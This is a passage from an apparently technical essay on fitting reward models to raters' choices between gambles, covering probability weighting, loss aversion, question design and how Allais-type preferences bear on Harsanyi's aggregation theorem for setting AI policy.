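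That makes the model a poor substitute for a person. The model valued every dollar equally, and a rater who valued every minute equally would have said that 75 minutes was halfway in value between 30 and 120. The rater in the trade-off questions said 65. The model's answers also can't show whether people follow expected utility, and they were unstable. When the prompt told the model to feel mild fear, it never gambled.

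*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely had circular preferences, but that some chose between identical options almost entirely by position. A developer should therefore show a model each pair of options in both orders. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94.4% of their other choices, but found a gap between those utilities and how the models behaved. Consistent answers from a model are therefore weak evidence even of how that model behaves.

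It makes more sense to give a model some of a particular rater's earlier answers, ask it what she would choose, and test its predictions on other gambles she has already answered. If it predicts close to 89% of those answers, it could fill in answers to some of the questions there wasn't time to ask her. Models can also help check the survey before any rater sees it. If a capable reasoning model picks an option that is worse in every way than the alternative, the developer should check the wording first.

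## Fitting a reward model to answers about gambles

Comparisons and gambles can train the same reward model with the same loss, because a comparison between two finished responses is a choice between two gambles that each have one possible outcome.

### One loss for both kinds of question

Let $r_i$ be the reward model's score for response $i$. The value of a gamble $f$ is a weighted sum of the scores of its possible responses, and the chance that a rater picks $f$ over another gamble $g$ depends on the difference in value:

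$$V(f)=\sum_i \omega_i\, r_i \qquad\qquad P(f \succ g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,[V(f)-V(g)]}}$$

Under expected utility, the weight $\omega_i$ is the stated probability of response $i$. If raters distort probabilities, $\omega_i$ is the decision weight from the rank-dependent formula. As before, $k$ is larger for more consistent raters, and the loss has the same form as for ordinary comparisons.

A finished response has a weight of 1, so the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when both options are finished responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is the binary logit model, which economists use for choices between two options. Because $w(1)=1$ however the rater weights other probabilities, comparisons of finished responses provide no information about probability weighting.

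Suppose the current scores are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, and $k$ is 20. A rater chooses between B for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Without weighting, B is worth 0.7 and the gamble 0.8, so the model predicts an 88% chance that she gambles. The loss is 0.13 if she gambles and 2.13 if she takes B. If she takes B, training pushes B's score up and the other two down. It pushes A's score down four times as hard as C's, because the gamble is four times as likely to give A.

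Ordinary training fixes $k$ at 1, because the network can learn gaps of any size between scores. When the data include both comparisons and gambles, the developer can keep $k$ at 1 for comparisons but should learn a separate value for gambles, because people may answer less consistently when they have to think about probabilities.

When the two kinds of answer disagree about spacing, with B halfway between C and A in the comparisons but at 0.7 in the gambles, the shared loss produces a compromise that depends on how many answers of each kind there are. Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, a developer who trusts the gambles more can pass each score through an adjustable increasing curve $h$ before using it in a comparison:

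$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[h(r_A)-h(r_B)]}}$$

This curve can map 0.7 to the midpoint, so the comparisons mainly determine the order of the responses, and the gambles the spacing between them. Each category of prompt may need its own curve.

For a neural reward model, training then takes six steps:

1. Store each question as two lists of responses with their probabilities, plus the rater's choice. A finished response is a list with one entry.
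2. Score every response in the question. Ten gambles about the same three responses need only three scores.
3. Convert the probabilities into weights. If the model includes probability weighting, rank the responses by their current scores first.
4. Add up the weighted scores for each option and calculate the probability of the rater's choice.
5. Average the loss over a batch that mixes comparisons and gambles. Adjust the network to reduce it, along with $k$ and the parameters of the weighting function.
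6. Check the predictions on gambles about new prompts, and stop when they no longer improve.

The ranking in step 3 can change during training, but this causes no sudden jumps because two responses have equal scores when they swap places.

Peterson and colleagues, who collected Choices13k, used the same kind of training to fit theories of choice in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Their most flexible network, which could value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, fitted people's choices best. With enough data, a developer may likewise find that neither expected utility nor prospect theory quite fits people's answers.

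### Telling utility from weighting

Training returns response scores and probability weights even when different combinations of the two fit the answers equally well. Suppose A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and a rater finds B as good as a 90% chance of A with C otherwise. The developer learns only that $u(B)=w(0.9)$. B could be worth 0.90 to someone who doesn't distort probabilities, or 0.71 to someone with Tversky and Kahneman's weights. Repeating the question wouldn't help, and neither would standard gambles about other responses, because each new response adds another unknown utility.

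The fixed-formula correction gets around this by assuming the weights in advance. To estimate them, the developer has to offer B at another probability, for example by asking whether the rater would rather have a 50% chance of B or a 45% chance of A, with C otherwise:

| Question | Values if B = 0.90, no weighting | Values if B = 0.71, with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| B for sure, or a 90% chance of A | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
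| A 50% chance of B, or a 45% chance of A | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.30 and 0.40 |

With $k$ at 20, the model with weighting predicts that she picks the chance of A 87% of the time, compared with 50% for the model without it. About ten answers would typically make one model 20 times as likely as the other.

This question can detect Tversky and Kahneman's weights but not every kind of weighting. Suppose a rater finds B as good as an even chance of A, with C otherwise. B is worth 0.5 if she doesn't distort probabilities and 0.25 if she squares them. Both accounts predict the same choice between any two options that each offer a chance of one good response and C otherwise, so questions of that type can't distinguish them. The developer needs gambles that can yield either A or B. An even chance of A or B is as good as a 75% chance of A if she doesn't distort probabilities, but only a 66% chance if she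 squares them.

Loss aversion is even harder to estimate. If the rater always treats B as her reference point, $\lambda$ multiplies only the step from B down to C, and the developer can't tell a large $\lambda$ from a large step by looking at her choices. The developer would have to vary the reference point or measure $\lambda$ with minutes or money. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* reports that Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers had trouble recovering loss aversion from data even with money, because the curvature of utility for losses could produce similar choices.

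Estimating all this for each rater takes many answers. *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* describes a study by Glöckner and Pachur in which 66 people made 138 choices each. Prospect theory, fitted to each person separately, predicted choices outside the fitting data better than expected utility did. At 18 seconds per choice, a rater would need about 41 minutes to answer that many questions. It takes less time to estimate one weighting function for all raters and adjust it for an individual only when their answers strongly support the change.

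A rater's preferences may also shift from one choice to the next, and *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* explores this possibility in simulations. For example, a rater who follows expected utility with $k$ at 20 might value B at 0.5 half of the time and at 0.9 the other half. She would take a 90% chance of A over a certain B 75% of the time. A model that fixes B at 0.7 can match this rate only by lowering $k$ to 5.5. If the developer then divides both chances by four, the model predicts that she picks the chance of A 57% of the time, but she actually picks it 69% of the time. A probability weighting function could curve to close that gap, even though she doesn't distort probabilities.

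### Choosing gambles that determine the utilities

Chen and Liu study a simpler case, in which one person chooses between gambles over money and follows expected utility apart from random errors. They estimate her utility for each amount, $u$, and the size of her errors, $\sigma = 1/k$. They require utility to rise with money at a rate that doesn't increase.

Her choices depend only on the ratio $u/\sigma$, so the fit treats that ratio as the unknown. The log-likelihood is concave in the ratios and the constraints on the shape of the curve are linear, so the problem is a convex program and any local optimum is also a global optimum. The best outcome has a utility of 1, so its ratio is $1/\sigma$, and dividing the other outcomes' ratios by $1/\sigma$ gives their utilities.

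The same calculation would work for a fixed list of responses to one prompt, with the known ranking replacing the requirement that more money is better. It doesn't extend to a neural reward model, whose scores depend on the network's parameters in a complicated way. It also fails if the developer estimates probability weights at the same time, because the weights multiply the utilities.

Two extreme cases are worth checking for. If no permitted utilities give the gambles a rater chose a higher total expected utility than the ones she rejected, the best fit has infinitely large errors and predicts her choices no better than a coin toss. If some set of utilities explains every choice, the estimated error shrinks towards zero, and the developer has to set a minimum for it.

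Chen and Liu prove that with $N$ different outcomes and $K$ sufficiently varied choices, the error in the estimated ratios shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{N/K}$. Twice as many outcomes therefore require about twice as many choices for the same error. The bound is a poor guide to the actual number of choices needed, though, because it contains a factor of $2+2e^{2c}$, where $c$ is the largest value of $k$ that the method allows. Chen and Liu set $c$ to 100 in their simulations, which makes the factor more than $10^{87}$.

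The bound is more useful for deciding what to ask next. Each question can be written as a list of how much the probability of each outcome differs between the two options, leaving out the worst outcome. If the choice is between B for sure and an 80% chance of A, the list is +1 for B and −0.8 for A. The developer wants these lists to point in many different directions. More precisely, if the matrix $P$ has one list per row, the smallest eigenvalue of $P^{\top}P/K$ should be as large as possible. A good next question tests the combination of utilities that the earlier questions constrain least. If two responses have had equal chances in every earlier question, the next question could be an ordinary comparison between them.

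This rule leaves out how predictable the answer is. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveals about a quantity, also multiplies each question's contribution by $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of one of the two answers. An evenly balanced question then counts about 13 times as much as one the rater would answer the same way 98% of the time. But $P$ depends on the utilities the developer is trying to find, so it makes sense to start with varied questions and switch to balanced ones once the developer has rough estimates.

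Chen and Liu also suggest adding outcomes gradually. In each round, the developer asks a fresh set of varied questions about the current outcomes, plus one question that introduces a new outcome. A developer who starts with three outcomes would have asked 75 questions by the end of the tenth round, which covers 12 outcomes.

They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker whose utility for sums up to $100,000 rose more and more slowly. When they estimated $\sigma$ along with the utilities, the error fell steadily as the number of choices increased. When they fixed $\sigma$ at 1 or 100 instead of its true value of 10, the error barely changed however many choices they added. Assuming the correct general shape for the utility curve also reduced the number of choices needed. A further test used 200 possible outcomes and compared gambles that were varied enough to determine every utility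 with gambles that weren't:

| Number of choices | Largest error in $u/\sigma$, varied gambles | Largest error in $u/\sigma$, insufficiently varied gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Varied gambles clearly did better, but the errors in both columns are large. Utilities were between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ was 10, so the true ratios all lie between 0 and 0.1. After 1,000 varied choices, the largest error was bigger than that range, and guessing zero for every outcome would have been more accurate. Some of the error may come from $\sigma$ rather than the shape of the utility curve, but Chen and Liu did not measure the two separately.

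The simulated decision-maker also chose almost at random. It would choose $100,000 for certain over nothing only 52.5% of the time. A rater with $k = 20$ has $\sigma = 0.05$, so a developer should need far fewer answers from her than these simulations suggest.

### Simulated raters who distort risk

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested how much it matters if raters distort probabilities and the developer assumes they don't. They simulated a robot that moves among pedestrians in places such as corridors and doorways. The robot has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene, which made it a gamble over 50 outcomes. The reward for an outcome is a weighted sum of five features:

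- the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian
- how far it makes pedestrians change course
- its progress towards its goal
- the smoothness of its path
- the number of collisions

Simulated raters then compared pairs of actions. One kind followed expected utility, one followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, and one had stronger versions of the same biases. The third kind counted losses three times as heavily as gains, and would have treated a loss that occurred in one run out of 50 as having a 14% chance.

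Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the comparisons. Both used the Bradley-Terry loss, but one assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the parameters of prospect theory along with the reward. The researchers then had each learner choose actions in new scenes and measured its regret, meaning how much less the simulated rater valued the learner's choice than the rater's favourite action.

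When the raters followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. When the raters followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret. Prospect theory includes expected utility as a special case, so the prospect-theory learner could in principle have done equally well, but it had to use some of its data to estimate extra parameters that weren't needed.

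Tung and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and all the raters were simulated. The raters followed the same theory that the richer learner assumed, and they responded to all 50 outcomes of each action, whereas a person would see a few runs or a short description.

The results are also limited evidence about the learned rewards, because regret is calculated with the rater's distorted probabilities. A learner can score well by imitating her choices, even if its estimate of how much she minds a collision is wrong. Testing whether the learner had separated her values from her distortions would require scoring its rewards with the true probabilities as well.

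Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, fit both kinds of model to people's choices. In one task, 50 participants chose how to build a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most participants chose the stable tower, and the prospect-theory model matched their choices much better than a model that assumed people mostly maximize their average points.

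This comparison is an easier test for prospect theory than fitting a reward model would be. Kwon and colleagues' simpler model had to value every point equally, so it could predict at most an even split when a majority chose the stable tower. Expected utility with a curved scale could explain the same majority if 20 points were worth more than a fifth as much as 105. A developer who is learning the rewards can always adjust them to fit a single choice like this. Kwon and colleagues also warn that prospect theory's extra parameters can overfit when data is scarce.

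### What to optimise after fitting

Once the developer has estimates of both the rewards and the weights, there are two ways to use them. One is to keep only the rewards and train the model to maximize their average under the true probabilities. The other is to keep the raters' weights in the objective as well. Take the rater whose utility for B is 0.71, and compare always giving B with giving A 80% of the time and C otherwise:

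| Objective | Always B | 80% A, 20% C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 0.71 | 0.80 | The mixture |
| Rewards with her weights | 0.71 | 0.61 | Always B |

Ordinary RLHF already maximizes average reward, so it can use the rewards alone without any change. Keeping the weights as well requires a different training algorithm, because a response's weight depends on how it ranks among everything else the model might produce. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops such algorithms, but it assumes the utility function is given and leaves learning it to future work.

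*KTO* (2024) is a method for training language models on responses that people have marked as good or bad. It uses prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses but leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of responses a model might give. This argument works well for a chatbot, whose users receive one response and don't know the odds of the others, but it is weaker for an agent that tells its user there is a 3% chance of losing a file and asks whether to go ahead.

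In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the probability weighting. They argue that training should reflect how likely a model's outputs seem to people, and they assume that people distort these probabilities as they do the chances of winning money. They also prove that clipping, a common technique that limits how far one update can change a model, is a special case of their method. In their instruction-following experiments, models trained on fresh responses beat a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on stored responses did. Their method closed this gap using stored responses.

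The method also worked on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where models could be trained with fresh responses collected up to 64 times less often without doing worse. Human perception has little to do with whether a mathematical answer is right, so the benefit may come from more stable training. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure any rater's weights, so their results don't show whether users would want a model to share their distortions.

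For a chatbot or a ready-made tool, using the rewards alone is therefore the better default, while there is more reason to keep the user's weights in a proxy. The weights also help predict what people will do. In another experiment by Kwon and colleagues, ten people built towers with a real robot arm. The arm finished sooner and got in their way less when it predicted that they would avoid risk.

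For either objective, the developer must first separate the rewards from the weights. If the developer assumes expected utility and gives B a reward of 0.90, the reward model will score a 50% chance of B the same as a 45% chance of A. Her true utility for B is 0.71, which makes the 45% chance of A better whether the developer keeps her weights (0.40 against 0.30) or drops them (0.45 against 0.36).

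## Whether the answers satisfy Harsanyi's premise about individuals

Harsanyi's theorem gives a developer a reason to add up users' utilities, but it assumes that each user's preferences over gambles follow expected utility. People who make Allais's choices violate that assumption.

### How Allais preferences break the theorem

Suppose every user makes Allais's choices about the care-home reports, which may be excellent (G), solid (S) or useless (F). In the sure-thing pair, they prefer S for certain to the gamble. In the long-shot pair, they prefer the 10% chance of G to the 11% chance of S.

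A developer compares four policies, each of which gives every user one of these options. Unanimity requires society to have the same two preferences as the users, so society also violates independence. On a scale where F has utility 0 and G has utility 1, one preference requires the social utility of S to be above 0.91 and the other requires it to be below 0.91, so no value fits both.

So either society doesn't follow expected utility, or it sometimes goes against a preference that every user shares. Harsanyi's original unanimity premise wouldn't force this choice, because it covers only cases where every user is indifferent. But a society could satisfy that premise by being indifferent between all policies, which wouldn't help a developer choose one.

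A single user with Allais preferences can be enough to cause the problem. If Ann has such preferences and the developer can change her policy without affecting Bob, then Bob is indifferent between her options. The stronger unanimity premise then requires society to rank those options as Ann does, so society has Allais preferences too. When everyone has to share one policy, a single user who prefers S in both pairs removes the conflict, because users no longer agree about the long-shot pair.

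### Whether people take back their choices

In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, D'Aspremont and Mongin describe Harsanyi as treating the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms as a norm of rationality. A defender of the theorem can therefore argue that people's first answers are the wrong ones to use. When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw Allais's problem, he made choices that contradicted his own theory. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. If most raters did the same, a developer could use their considered preferences instead.

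Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 by giving people an argument against their own choices and letting them choose again. Allais's choices remained the most common violation. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that only 29 people took part and the choices were hypothetical, but that later experiments with real money supported the result. In one of them, 147 people chose twice in this way. Savage's argument and Allais's each persuaded some people, and the number who violated independence barely changed, from 60 to 61. At first, about as many of the violators made Allais's choices as made the reverse ones, but afterwards 50 made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse ones.

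In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the axioms. They showed 110 students six axioms as simple diagrams and asked whether the students wanted to have a later choice made for them according to each rule. For independence, 83% said yes, but only 14% did for a rule requiring the opposite. The students then chose between gambles. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had picked, they could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged. Across the six axioms, they changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%.

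The results for independence alone are weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a simpler version online with 500 people:

| What people did about the conflict | Independence, laboratory (96 cases) | Independence, online (471 cases) | Opposite rule, online (216 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left it | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 16% | 24% | 22% |
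| Something else | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Online, people who had picked the opposite rule were just as willing to change their choices to fit it. Some may simply have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. People who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking dropped the independence axiom about as often as they changed their choices to fit it, while those who scored below average changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom.

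Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people regard it as a mistake to violate transitivity or the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change a choice. They found no such evidence for independence. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out, so a rater who keeps her choices hasn't necessarily rejected the axiom.

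Herweg and colleagues tested branch independence, the part of the axiom that matters for Allais's pairs. It requires that changing the result on tickets 1–89 from S to F in both options not change the choice. Only 40% of their 237 students wanted their choices made by this rule, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. One possible reason is that Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite rules, which may have made the real axioms look sensible by comparison, while Herweg and colleagues left them out. Across four axioms, Herweg and colleagues classified about 70% of the clear-cut violations as intentional, because the students ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. However, they had picked gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret, so the figure probably overstates how often people would reject the axioms elsewhere.

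*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) provides the strongest evidence for the axioms. It split independence into six simple steps and asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement income. The students then saw pairs of their own choices and could revise them. Among the 237 who returned for a second session, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Students revised 46.0% of conflicting choices but only 1.9% of consistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked.

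The exception among the six steps was "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", where Benjamin and colleagues found no fall in violations. They connect this step with judging a result against what might have happened instead. Such a comparison is one natural reason for making Allais's first choice, because F would feel bad after turning down a certain S. Reconsideration may therefore correct people's slips but leave the attitude behind Allais's choices unchanged.

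Giving raters both arguments before they revise their answers would probably bring many of them closer to expected utility, but it is unlikely to make all of them conform to it.

### The dispute over independence

Raters who keep their choices may have good reasons. Savage objects that only tickets 90–100 should matter, and that these tickets offer the same choice in both pairs.

Allais denied that one can judge the tickets separately. He thought a reasonable person may care about how spread out the possible results are as well as their average, and may especially value safety when one option is completely safe, as in the sure-thing pair. He also suggested studying how sensible people choose to find out what is rational, rather than assuming the axioms and calling anyone who breaks them irrational.

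The philosopher Lara Buchak has turned this kind of defence into a precise theory. Besides utilities and probabilities, each person has a function $r(p)$, which measures how much a chance $p$ of doing better matters to her. The formula is prospect theory's rank-dependent one with $r$ in place of $w$, but Buchak treats $r$ as part of what a rational person may care about when she knows the true odds.

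Suppose a user's $r(p)$ is $p^2$. She prefers S for certain if

$$u(S) > 0.10^2 + (0.99^2-0.10^2)\,u(S)$$

which holds when $u(S)$ is above 0.33. She tries for G in the long-shot pair if $0.11^2\,u(S) < 0.10^2$, which holds when $u(S)$ is below 0.83. Anyone between these values makes both of Allais's choices without misjudging a single probability.

The usual objection is that such a person can give up something and get nothing in return. Suppose a user who shows the common-ratio effect has a 25% chance of S. She prefers a 20% chance of G, so she gives up a minute of her time to swap. The draw happens in two stages. She has a 75% chance of getting F at the first stage, and otherwise she reaches the second stage with an 80% chance of G. She prefers S for certain, so at that point she gives up another minute to swap back. Overall, she again has a 25% chance of S, but she loses one minute if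 she gets F at the first stage and two if she doesn't. *Money-Pump Arguments* concludes that there are compelling arguments of this general kind for completeness, transitivity and independence.

The user could foresee the second swap and refuse the first, or make the first swap and stick to her plan. Refusing leaves her with a gamble she likes less, and sticking to the plan means turning down S when she would rather have it. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, also argues that someone who doesn't follow the axiom can still order her options and choose consistently. The money pump shows that someone with Allais preferences can lose money. But a user may understand and accept that, so the developer can't just assume she is mistaken.

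### If society gives up expected utility

If these preferences are reasonable, perhaps society should share them. This is easy when every user faces the same gamble but much harder when users get different reports.

Suppose four users have identical preferences and weight probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated. F is worth 0 and G is worth 1 to each of them. Assume that society doesn't care which user gets which report. Also assume that if all the possible results of a draw are equally good, the draw is as good as any one of them. Now give G to one user and F to the other three:

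1. This is as good as drawing the lucky user at random from all four. Each user then has a 25% chance of G, which she finds as good as a sure report worth 0.291. By unanimity, society finds the draw as good as giving everyone a report worth 0.291.
2. It is also as good as drawing the lucky user from just Ann and Bob. Each of them has an even chance of G, which is as good to them as a sure report worth 0.421. So society finds it as good as giving those reports to Ann and Bob, and F to the other two.
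3. That arrangement is as good as drawing at random the two users who get the 0.421 reports. Each user then has an even chance of one, which she finds as good as a sure report worth 0.421 × 0.421, or 0.177.

Society is therefore indifferent between giving everyone 0.291 and giving everyone 0.177, although all four users prefer 0.291. Under expected utility, both numbers would be 0.25, so there would be no conflict. With $r(p)=p^2$, there is no conflict in this example, but there is one in a similar example where one user gets F and the other three get G.

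A developer could avoid this problem by dropping the assumption about draws. The social value would then be the sum of the values of the users' gambles, each calculated with that user's own weights. This respects unanimity over gambles, but it ranks a fair draw far below every result the draw could have. If three named users get G and the fourth gets F, the total is 3, whichever three they are. If the developer instead draws lots to decide which three get G, each user has a 75% chance of G, which has a weight of 0.568, and the total falls to 2.27.

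The developer could instead drop unanimity. Another of Harsanyi's theorems ranks policies by what a sympathetic observer would want if she had an equal chance of being each user. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that this observer follows expected utility and takes on each user's preferences, so the theorem requires users to follow expected utility too. But a developer could imagine an observer with Allais preferences. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, she values giving one of four users an excellent report and the rest F at 0.291. She values giving Ann and Bob each a sure report worth 0.45, and the other two F, at 0.421 × 0.45, or 0.19. So she would rather draw lots between Ann and Bob for the excellent report, even though both prefer their sure reports to the draw and the other two users get F either way.

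### Weaker premises

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* that the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem holds almost unchanged without two of its four axioms, continuity and completeness. Each person's utility may then be a list of numbers instead of a single number, with later entries used only to break ties. This allows for a rater who won't accept any chance of a fatal response. The first number on her list could record the chance of death, and the second could cover everything else.

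Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who can't always decide between two options. Each person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose Maya values the cautious answer about painkillers, B, at between 0.85 and 0.95, and Tom values it at between 0.45 and 0.55. With equal weights, B's average value is between 0.65 and 0.75. If society's set of utility functions includes all these averages, society prefers an 80% chance of the best answer over B, but it can't rank a 70% chance against B.

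Under the usual unanimity premise, society could ignore some combinations of Maya's and Tom's utilities. Kurata and Nakamura add a second premise, that if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. They prove that society must then consider every combination. When society can't rank the options, the developer still has to choose a policy, but can at least see that raters haven't settled the question.

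Both results still assume independence, so they don't cover raters who knowingly reject it. But they may cover some people who make Allais's choices for a different reason. If a rater thinks S could be worth anything from 0.85 to 0.95, then in each of Allais's pairs, some of her utilities rank one option higher and some rank the other higher. She can therefore pick either option in each pair without violating independence. Isaac Levi explained the paradox this way. This is another reason to let raters answer "I can't decide".

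### Unanimity over sure outcomes only

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept unanimity for sure outcomes but reject it for gambles. One reason is that everyone may agree to a gamble because each person hopes to win, even though somebody is certain to lose. On this view, society's preferences can follow expected utility even if users' preferences don't, because users' preferences over gambles no longer constrain society's.

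The developer can no longer use the coin tosses to rule out multiplying utilities, so the argument for adding them fails. Suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 0.9 and Bob 0.3, and another gives both of them 0.55. The first policy has the higher sum, 1.2 to 1.1, but the second has the higher product, 0.30 to 0.27.

Harsanyi also endorsed an argument for adding utilities that doesn't use probabilities. It assumes that a trade-off between some users doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. But multiplying utilities also meets this condition, since it gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. So the argument supports adding up some number for each user, but it doesn't show that the number should be her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

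The weaker premise would also rarely help to choose a policy, because nearly every policy is a gamble over responses. It would settle few comparisons between gambles beyond those where one stochastically dominates the other.

### Adding up corrected utilities

A compromise is to correct each rater's answers for probability weighting and loss aversion, add up the resulting utilities, and weight outcomes by their true probabilities. The social ranking then follows expected utility, and the answers about gambles still determine how far apart the responses are in utility. Harsanyi's theorem applies to the corrected preferences, but the policy may go against the preferences people actually have.

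Suppose Maya's corrected utility for S is 0.80 and Tom's is 0.70, and both weight probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated. Both make Allais's choices:

| Option for both users | Value to Maya, with her weights | Value to Tom, with his weights | Sum of corrected expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| S for certain | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.500 |
| 10% G, 89% S, 1% F | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.535 |
| 11% chance of S, otherwise F | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.165 |
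| 10% chance of G, otherwise F | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.200 |

The developer gives both users the gamble in the sure-thing pair, although both prefer S for certain. In the long-shot pair, the developer chooses the option they prefer. If their corrected utilities had averaged more than 0.91, the developer would have given them S for certain in the sure-thing pair but overruled them in the long-shot pair.

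This corrects an error if Maya and Tom misunderstood the odds and would change their minds after seeing the tickets. It is paternalistic if they understand the odds, have read Savage's argument and still want S.

The developer could ask raters in advance for permission to overrule their answers. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of students gave something close to this permission when they let the independence axiom determine a choice for them, with real money at stake. But they gave it before seeing any conflict between the axiom and their own choices, and some withdrew it afterwards. Herweg and colleagues presented branch independence differently and found far less support for it. A developer should therefore ask again once raters have seen a policy that overrules them. For those who object, it would be more honest to call the corrected sum the developer's own judgment than to say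 that Harsanyi's theorem requires it.

### Attitudes to gambles and actual benefit

Sen and Weymark's objection would remain even if every rater followed expected utility theory. A person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe which gambles she accepts, but they needn't match how much she benefits from each outcome.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has ten units and the other has none, the sum is only 3.16, although total well-being is the same. A society that maximized the sum of these utilities would give extra weight to helping the worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism, instead of maximizing total well-being.

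The same thing could be true of Maya and Tom, who in the original example valued B at 0.9 and 0.5 on scales from 0 for the harmful answer to 1 for the best one:

| | Maya | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Benefit from B, if utility equals benefit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Benefit from B, if utility is the square root of benefit | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

No question about gambles can distinguish the last two rows, because Maya and Tom would give the same answers in both cases. But the difference can still affect which policy a developer chooses. Suppose the alternative to B is a policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the harmful one otherwise, so its average is 0.60 on either scale. A developer who adds utilities chooses B, while one who adds benefits may choose the alternative.

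The gap closes if a gamble is good for someone exactly to the extent that it raises her expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this Bernoulli's Hypothesis. It implies that a coin toss that would either double someone's well-being or reduce it to zero is just as good for her as keeping the well-being she has. They note that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Greaves's reply to Sen and Weymark supports using the hypothesis to define a scale for well-being, but the developer can't use it to determine whether Maya values B highly because B helps her or because she dislikes risk.

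The difficulty is worse if society is impartial, meaning that it doesn't care who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given the rest of the theorem, everyone's utility must then depend on well-being in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risk. If each of A, B and C leaves Maya as well off as Tom, they can't value B at 0.9 and 0.5. The developer must conclude that the responses benefit them differently or that at least one of the theorem's premises fails.

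A developer could get some evidence about benefit without using gambles, by asking raters whether replacing C with B is a bigger improvement than replacing B with A. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe this kind of comparison as the most general way to measure well-being. If Maya considers the first improvement nine times as large, that supports reading her 0.9 as B's benefit. If she considers it only four times as large, B's benefit is 0.8, and the remaining 0.1 probably reflects caution.

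### The weights between people

These answers don't determine how much each person should count. Suppose Maya takes blood-pressure tablets and could end up in hospital if she believed the harmful answer, while Tom is just curious. Giving both of them a scale from 0 to 1 treats their stakes as equal. With equal weights, B averages 0.70 and loses to a 75% chance of the best answer. If Maya has three times as much at stake, B's weighted average is 0.80 and it wins, even though both raters' answers about gambles are the same.

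D'Aspremont and Mongin discuss a related objection from Sen, that the formula isn't really a utilitarian rule if its weights depend on the particular utilities being added. They solve this by letting each person's utility scale vary and requiring that society's ranking stay the same when people swap utilities. This makes the weights equal, but only if the utilities are already in comparable units.

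Harsanyi thought that anyone who ranks options rationally and impartially for several people has to act as if they could compare how much each person gains, even without the facts to do so objectively. A developer who trains one model for everyone is in that position. One option is to ask a panel how many users like Tom would have to get the best answer instead of the harmful one to matter as much as one user like Maya getting it. The panel's answer would be a moral judgment, but the developer could publish it and let people argue with it. If the developer just gives every rater a scale from 0 to 1, the developer is still making that kind of judgment, but no one notices.
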